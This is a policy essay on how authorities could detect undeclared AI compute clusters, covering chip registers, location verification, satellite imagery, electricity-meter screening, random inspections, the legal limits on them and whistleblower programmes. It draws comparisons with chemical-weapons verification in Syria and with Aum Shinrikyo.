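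The possibility of a challenge inspection did not deter Assad's government, which kept undeclared bombs for more than a decade while any other member could have asked to inspect the places where they were stored. Defenders of the challenge inspection argue that it deters cheating even if nobody uses it. That may be true of some governments, but there is no way to count the weapons they would otherwise have built.

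### A sarin plant near Mount Fuji

Private groups can hide chemical weapons too. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that expected an apocalyptic war, built a sarin plant at its compound in Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji. It planned to make about 70 tonnes. Leaks and accidents kept the plant from working as intended, and the group made the sarin it used in much smaller batches. In June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands.

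Neighbours were the first to notice the site, complaining in July 1994 of a foul smell from the compound. That autumn, police tested soil nearby and found a breakdown product of sarin. A national newspaper, the Yomiuri Shimbun, published the finding on 1 January 1995. In response, the group destroyed most of its stock and disguised the plant. Police planned a raid for 22 March, and the group attacked the subway two days earlier, apparently to disrupt the raid. Japan had no law that specifically banned making sarin until that April.

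The CWC took effect two years later, too late to stop the group, and its declarations probably would not have done so anyway. People making nerve gas for an attack would not declare it. The group bought its raw materials through front companies, largely within Japan, and the treaty's trade figures leave out domestic sales. Firms that only use a Schedule 3 chemical have nothing to declare, whatever the quantity, because the duty falls on producers. The small batches the group completed would also have been far below the one-tonne threshold for most Schedule 2 chemicals.

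A stricter national system, with a duty like Britain's to report even small quantities of listed chemicals, might have done better. It would have forced the front companies either to file false reports or to break the law by staying silent. Police could then have acted on a reporting offence months before they could prove anything about sarin. Suppliers might also have helped if they had known to ask why a new company with no customers wanted so much of a weapons ingredient.

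The treaty would have helped mainly by requiring each member to make chemical weapons a crime for everyone on its territory. Such a law would have given the police who found sarin residue in the autumn of 1994 clear grounds to investigate the compound for making sarin. Japan later declared the plant to the OPCW as a former chemical weapons production facility, after the police had occupied it.

### What carries over to clusters

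Chip sellers' delivery lists are the counterpart of chemical trade records, and the 70% mismatch rate is a reason to be careful when comparing them with owners' declarations. Suppose a country has 145 declared clusters, each with two deliveries a year. If 70% of the 290 deliveries failed to match and each mismatch took half a day to settle, the authority would spend about 100 working days on them, two-fifths of the time it needs for 30 inspections. It could avoid much of this work by having sellers and owners report each delivery individually, with the same serial numbers and the same date. If sellers used the invoice date and owners used the day they switched the machines on, there would be false mismatches every winter for machines invoiced in one year and switched on in the next.

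A hidden private cluster is more like Aum's compound than Assad's arsenal, because the government wants to find it. The authority should be able to act on a missing declaration alone, without proving that the owner used the chips harmfully.

An authority that hears of an undeclared cluster should send someone the same day to record serial numbers and seal the machines. Aum had nearly three months between the newspaper report and the raid, and the 75 cylinders vanished while officials arranged a safe visit. Servers are easier to move than a chemical plant or cylinders, and they leave no residue in the soil. Once they are gone, inspectors would have to rely on invoices, electricity bills and people who worked at the site.

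Former staff are likely to be the best source, as they were in Syria. The Syrian experts described the cylinders only after their government had fallen, but a technician who leaves a drug company can speak at any time if the law protects them from dismissal and lawsuits. Small clusters have few staff who could come forward, so the authority may wait a long time for a report.

An international rule would face the harder problem of governments that hide their own clusters. Its inspectors would need the right to request access themselves, which the OPCW lacks in Sudan, and many governments would resist granting it. The inspectors could at least keep a list of unresolved issues, as the OPCW did for Syria. For a decade the OPCW refused to call Syria's declaration complete and kept a numbered list of its reasons, so its inspectors had questions ready when a cooperative government took over.

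## Finding clusters that nobody declared

An authority looking for undeclared clusters can use outsiders' records of AI chips and their electricity use, an advantage the OPCW lacked in Syria. These records exist because only a few companies make AI chips, and every chip uses a lot of electricity for as long as it runs. They become less useful as clusters get smaller, and most private clusters are small.

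Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a facility can be before each method of finding it fails. They divide enforcing a compute rule into three jobs: watching the chips an authority knows about, making sure that new chips go to known owners, and finding the existing chips it has missed. They conclude that the third becomes unworkable first. They expect authorities to find most facilities that nobody is deliberately hiding down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and far fewer below that. A declaration threshold of 400 H100-equivalents would be 25 times lower. The 10,000 figure rests on one published study, and they add that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

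| Evidence | Smallest cluster it can reveal | What the authority learns |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and a chip register | a single chip | the first buyer, and later owners if they report resales |
| Location checks built into chips | a single chip | the country |
| Cooling suppliers' sales lists | about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer with liquid cooling | the buyer and the delivery address |
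| Satellite images | about 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 megawatts) | the building |
| Electricity records | about 16 chips on their own meter, or a fifth of the load on a shared one | the address of the meter |
| Whistleblowers | no fixed limit, but few people know about a small cluster | often the exact room |

### Sales records and a register of chips

Public data already link most AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a company. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough for 2,500 clusters of 400 chips. Even for the traced chips, Epoch has estimated only how many each company owns, not where they are.

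A register that recorded each chip's serial number at the factory and every later transfer would do more. Baker and colleagues call this verifying the chain of custody. They would check a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction, to confirm that each is where its owner says. They say this method and whistleblower programmes could still work if a developer split its work among fairly small clusters. Satellites and power meters have to pick out a building, and the building around a small cluster looks like its neighbours. A register tracks each chip by its serial number, whatever the size of the cluster it is in.

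Koopmanschap and Barten also think that tracking new chips would keep working at any threshold, because so few factories make them. Small numbers of chips could still go missing in transport, but the larger gap is chips bought before the register began. Baker and colleagues suggest that many of their owners could register them retroactively. If the world's AI computing power kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, these older chips would provide only about 6% of it three years after the register started. But they would still work, and a million H100s is about ten times the cluster size in the abandoned American proposal.

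Governments can also use two kinds of record they already collect. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose watching customs data for chip imports that far exceed what a region's declared facilities need. This would suit the many countries that import nearly all their AI chips. They also suggest that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. American banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and one such report in the early 2010s helped investigators uncover an international bribery scheme and seize more than $100 million. At 2025 prices, 400 H100s cost about $12.5 million. A bank might well question that payment if it came from a new company with no obvious business, but it would see nothing odd in a hospital buying servers. Bank reports would therefore help more with front companies than with owners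 who have never heard of the rule.

### Chips that report where they are

American lawmakers want to verify the location of some chips, mainly to stop smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would allow verification through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not comment.

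In the signal method, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, a server times a chip's reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters that such tracking would show roughly which country a chip is in. An authority could not find a machine room this way, but it could learn how many chips are missing from the register by comparing the number that reply from its territory with the number that owners have declared.

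The Chip Security Act would not let any authority make that comparison for chips inside the United States. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger without legal training, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a security mechanism for covered chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would not cover a chip that an American university buys from an American seller. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, which owners could predict, and prefers random or short-notice visits. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, stresses in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill does not require any mechanism that would hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch.

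In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named it among three chip bills that senators planned to add to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that three bills, probably the same ones, had the last approval they needed to be added. Congress had not yet published the final text.

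### Cooling equipment and satellite images

Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' documents could help reveal hidden data centres, because these buildings contain many specialised parts besides chips. How specialised the parts are depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling equipment at three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Typical cooling | Who else uses it |
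|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | mainly very large buildings |
| 1,000 | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A list of customers for large cooling towers would therefore be short enough to check. At 1,000 H100-equivalents a supplier's list would be full of hotels, and at 100 it would be useless. Customer lists for transformers and back-up generators have the same problem, since every hospital and many factories buy them. Liquid cooling may be an exception, because the most efficient new AI servers need it and it takes specialised equipment (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). Sellers of that equipment could give an authority a list of buyers that includes fairly small clusters.

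Satellite images also reveal data centres mostly through their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but must remove roughly 10 megawatts of heat. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore a strong clue that it is a data centre. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has rooftop chillers that look like a supermarket's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

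Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test that supports the 10-megawatt limit. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite pictures. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small sample, but a cluster of 400 H100s draws about half a megawatt, about the same as the smallest data centre the program missed. Pictures taken from aircraft are sharper, but they also show only the outside of the building.

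Satellites can therefore help find a few hundred private clusters at most, and the press has probably written about many of them. Satellites could miss even some of these. Koopmanschap and Barten think a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if somebody deliberately hid it.

### Electricity records

A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that electricity records become less useful at about the same cluster sizes as satellite images do. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kilowatts, as much as many medium-sized businesses, of which there are millions. Ansari adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

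Parshall, of the Canary Institute, is more hopeful. Parshall examines whether the smallest cluster that anyone has proposed to regulate, 16 H100s, would show up in American electricity data. Two eight-chip servers use about 16 kilowatts in practice and cooling adds about 60%, so the meter would record around 26 kilowatts. An average US household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the cluster would use about as much power as 20 homes. Parshall thinks this rules out household meters, which leaves about 21 million commercial and industrial meters.

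Most commercial buildings use too little power to be candidates. Only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million average more than 25 kilowatts. Parshall then uses the load factor, a building's average load divided by its peak. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that trains a model around the clock stays close to 1. Among buildings that average over 50 kilowatts, six of the 796 in a set of real measurements had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a government computer model of the national building stock, about eight of 492,000 did.

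With the first rate, inspectors would have to check about 3,700 buildings that have no undeclared cluster, and with the second, eight. Even 3,700 is manageable, since an inspector who has confirmed that a building is a cold store doesn't need to return every year. But a 16-chip cluster with its own meter averages 26 kilowatts, and Parshall gives no load factors for buildings between 25 and 50 kilowatts. The two data sets also include hardly any factories. A university cluster that is idle between projects would not have the flat profile.

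Parshall also considers whether utilities could notice a cluster on the roughly 200,000 feeder lines that carry power from substations to customers. A typical feeder carries about 6 megawatts on three wires, so 16 chips take about 1% of one wire's peak load. At a substation meter measuring a load of about a megawatt, a jump of 26 kilowatts would be seven or eight times the background noise at night. By day, ordinary equipment caused bigger jumps, and the cluster would stand out only if the utility compared meters at several levels. Parshall found no public data from the instruments that utilities install at the head of feeders, so their precision remains untested. False alarms would also be a serious problem, since one a day on each feeder would produce about six million a month.

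Some utilities already look for unusual loads. Malaysia's national utility detected 5,133 electricity thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025. The closest parallel comes from British Columbia, where indoor cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, used about 9,000 measuring devices to compare the energy entering parts of its network with the energy recorded by customers' meters. A gap between the two totals indicated theft. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates from police records that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts, or about as much as 16 chips.

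The details, which are in appendices that Parshall says AI mostly wrote, weaken the parallel. The estimate of 4,000 sites counts only the growers' lamps. With fans and cooling included, the estimate would be 1,200 to 1,700 sites drawing 57 to 81 kilowatts each, two or three times as much as the cluster. Theft had also been falling since 2012, and BC Hydro began adding the network devices to its theft detection only in October 2014, so customers' new smart meters probably account for most of the drop. Comparing totals also reveals only power that nobody pays for, and the owner of an undeclared cluster usually pays the electricity bill.

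### Searching behind shared meters

Many private clusters have no electricity meter of their own. A hospital's servers, for example, share a meter with the rest of the hospital, and nobody set it up that way to hide them. A 2018 government survey found data-centre rooms in about 116,000 US commercial buildings.

Parshall assumes that a utility would notice a cluster that made up at least a fifth of a site's average load. On that assumption, a 16-chip cluster could go unnoticed only at a site that averages about 128 kilowatts or more, and Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 such sites. Electricity records cannot narrow the search further, so inspectors would have to visit the sites.

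The paper works out how many random visits would expose a secret training run spread over many such clusters. Suppose that k of N possible sites contain a hidden cluster. One random visit misses them all with probability 1 − k/N, and n visits all miss with probability (1 − k/N)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about:

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

The number of hidden clusters, k, depends on the size of the run. A cluster of 16 H100s working for two years at 40% of its top speed with 8-bit numbers performs about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take about 124 clusters, and coordination overhead raises that to 131. The share of sites with a hidden cluster is then 131 in 235,000, or 0.056%. If inspectors made 2,650 visits a year for two years, n would be 5,300 and the formula would give a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster.

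| Size of the secret run | Hidden 16-chip clusters | Visits a year for a 95% chance in two years | Chance in two years with 200 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | about 24,000 | 2% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | about 2,650 | 20% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | about 270 | 89% |

Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites. For the smallest run, the formula gives 93% at 24,000 visits a year, slightly less than the 95% in Parshall's table. Parshall assumes that inspectors never visit the same site twice, which starts to matter once they visit a fifth of all sites.

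For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. An inspectorate that made 200 visits a year, as the OPCW does to industry, would have a one-in-five chance of finding any part of a 10²⁶ run within two years. Parshall adds that cheating is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is less than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. At a 20% chance, the penalty would have to be at least four times the gain to deter cheating, while at 95% about a twentieth of the gain would be enough.

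Parshall limited runs to two years because, under a treaty that slowed AI progress, a longer run would fall behind a later one on better hardware. At today's pace the limit would be about four and a half months. The shorter limit hardly changes the number of yearly visits needed for the larger runs. A 10²⁶ run would need over five times as many clusters to finish in that time, so inspectors visiting at the same yearly rate would still have a 95% chance of finding one of them before the run ended.

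The model rests on several assumptions, and most of them favour the inspectors:

- Every visit to the right site finds the cluster. If only half of them did, the 10²⁶ run would take about 5,300 visits a year.
- Inspectors know how large the hidden clusters are. If they had to allow for any size from 16 to 2,048 chips, they would need about 6,750 visits.
- All the power comes from the grid. The paper leaves sites that generate their own for later work.
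- The authority may read meter data, and the data are honest. This is plausible inside one country and much less so between rival governments.
- Screening catches every cluster that uses more than a fifth of its site's power. Parshall tried a crude test on 804 real meters, flagging any whose monthly use rose by 20% and stayed up for six months. It missed about a fifth of the 16-chip clusters that Parshall added to the data. Allowing for such misses nearly doubles the number of random visits.

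The crude test also flagged 17 of the 804 meters when no cluster was present. At that rate, checking the 943,000 larger commercial buildings would produce about 20,000 false leads. The 2,650 visits do not include following up those leads, so better screening may save more work than extra inspectors would.

Finding one cluster is also less useful for enforcing a reporting rule than it is in the model. If one organisation runs 131 linked clusters, finding one may expose the rest, but private owners who fail to declare have no connection to each other. Parshall's results imply about 21,000 possible sites for clusters of 128 chips and 700 for clusters of 2,048, so there might be around 5,000 for clusters of 400. If 50 undeclared clusters were spread among these 5,000 sites, 300 random visits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, but on average they would find three and miss 47.

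Checking chips from a register is cheaper. By the same formula, if 2% of registered chips are not where their owners say, 150 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. So few checks are enough because the share of problem cases is about 36 times higher than in Parshall's search for the 10²⁶ run. Most of the checks could be phone or video calls.

### Meter data and the law

Parshall leaves legal questions aside, except to note that American law protects businesses from searches less than it protects homes, and that inspectors can obtain administrative warrants. In 1978, after an Idaho businessman turned away an OSHA inspector, the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* that workplace inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. A judge may grant one without any sign of wrongdoing at that business, as long as the business was chosen under a neutral inspection plan.

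A random draw of declared clusters would probably pass that test if Congress gave the authority power to inspect them. A random draw from 235,000 businesses, nearly all of which have no AI cluster, would be harder to defend to a judge or to the owners, because inspectors would have no specific reason to pick any one business. The authority would be in a stronger position if it visited only businesses where two records disagreed, such as a seller's delivery list and the register.

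Courts treat aerial photographs more leniently. In 1986 the Supreme Court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to photograph a Dow Chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. Homes get much more protection. In 2001 the Court ruled that federal agents had needed a warrant to point a heat-sensing camera at the house of a man who grew cannabis under lamps. In 2018 a federal appeals court found that Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when its utility recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes, but it accepted the practice as reasonable, largely because the city was not gathering the data for law enforcement.

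Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about three times the use of an ordinary household, so that officers could look for cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued. A search for clusters could avoid most of this conflict, because a cluster of 400 H100s draws about 640 kilowatts with cooling, and an authority using that threshold could ignore household meters.

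Utilities could also run the test on their own computers and send the authority only the addresses of large customers whose load had risen sharply and then stayed flat. The authority would then not need to hold the meter data itself. Parshall's method mostly needs readings every 15 minutes or every hour, which around 85% of American commercial meters already take. The law should stop the authority from passing these addresses to police or tax officials. Otherwise utilities and their customers would have good reason to resist, as cryptocurrency miners did when the American energy agency demanded their data.

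### People who know about the cluster

An electrician who wired a hidden cluster can tell inspectors which room it is in, which no meter can do. Baker and colleagues therefore expect whistleblower programmes to work even when a developer splits its computing among small clusters. Parshall's example supports this: a 16-chip cluster needs hands-on work by a technician about once a year, so a run over 130 clusters would occupy one or two people full time. Each site would also involve electricians, internet providers and building staff, any of whom might wonder about the equipment.

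A single undeclared cluster of 400 chips has far fewer witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet the verifiers regularly in person. For a declared cluster, this could be as simple as showing technical staff the chip count on the form. Someone who installed 400 chips and reads 100 would know the form is wrong. If the owner has declared nothing, there is no form to show, so the authority would have to reach staff through trade associations, equipment installers and professional training.

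The United States already pays for such information in finance. Under a programme that began in 2010, people who report securities violations receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues give the example of Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million in 2016 for misusing customers' money, after which three whistleblowers shared $83 million. Congress may extend the idea to chips. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act without objection on 20 May 2026, according to California Insider, but the House had not yet passed it at that point. The bill would make the Commerce Department's export bureau set up a secure website for reports. Senator Rounds, who sponsored it with Senator Warner, said it would reward people with credible information (Senator Warner's office, 2026). It covers breaches of export controls, so it would not apply to an undeclared cluster at an American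 hospital.

Rewards that depend on penalties would be modest for small clusters. If an owner who hid 400 H100s paid a fine of about $1.25 million, a tenth of the chips' price, the whistleblower would receive between $125,000 and $375,000. That may not make up for a lost career in a small industry, so protection from dismissal would matter at least as much as the money. Staff could tell an owner who has not heard of the rule, and the authority could encourage this by paying rewards only when an owner had deliberately hidden a cluster.
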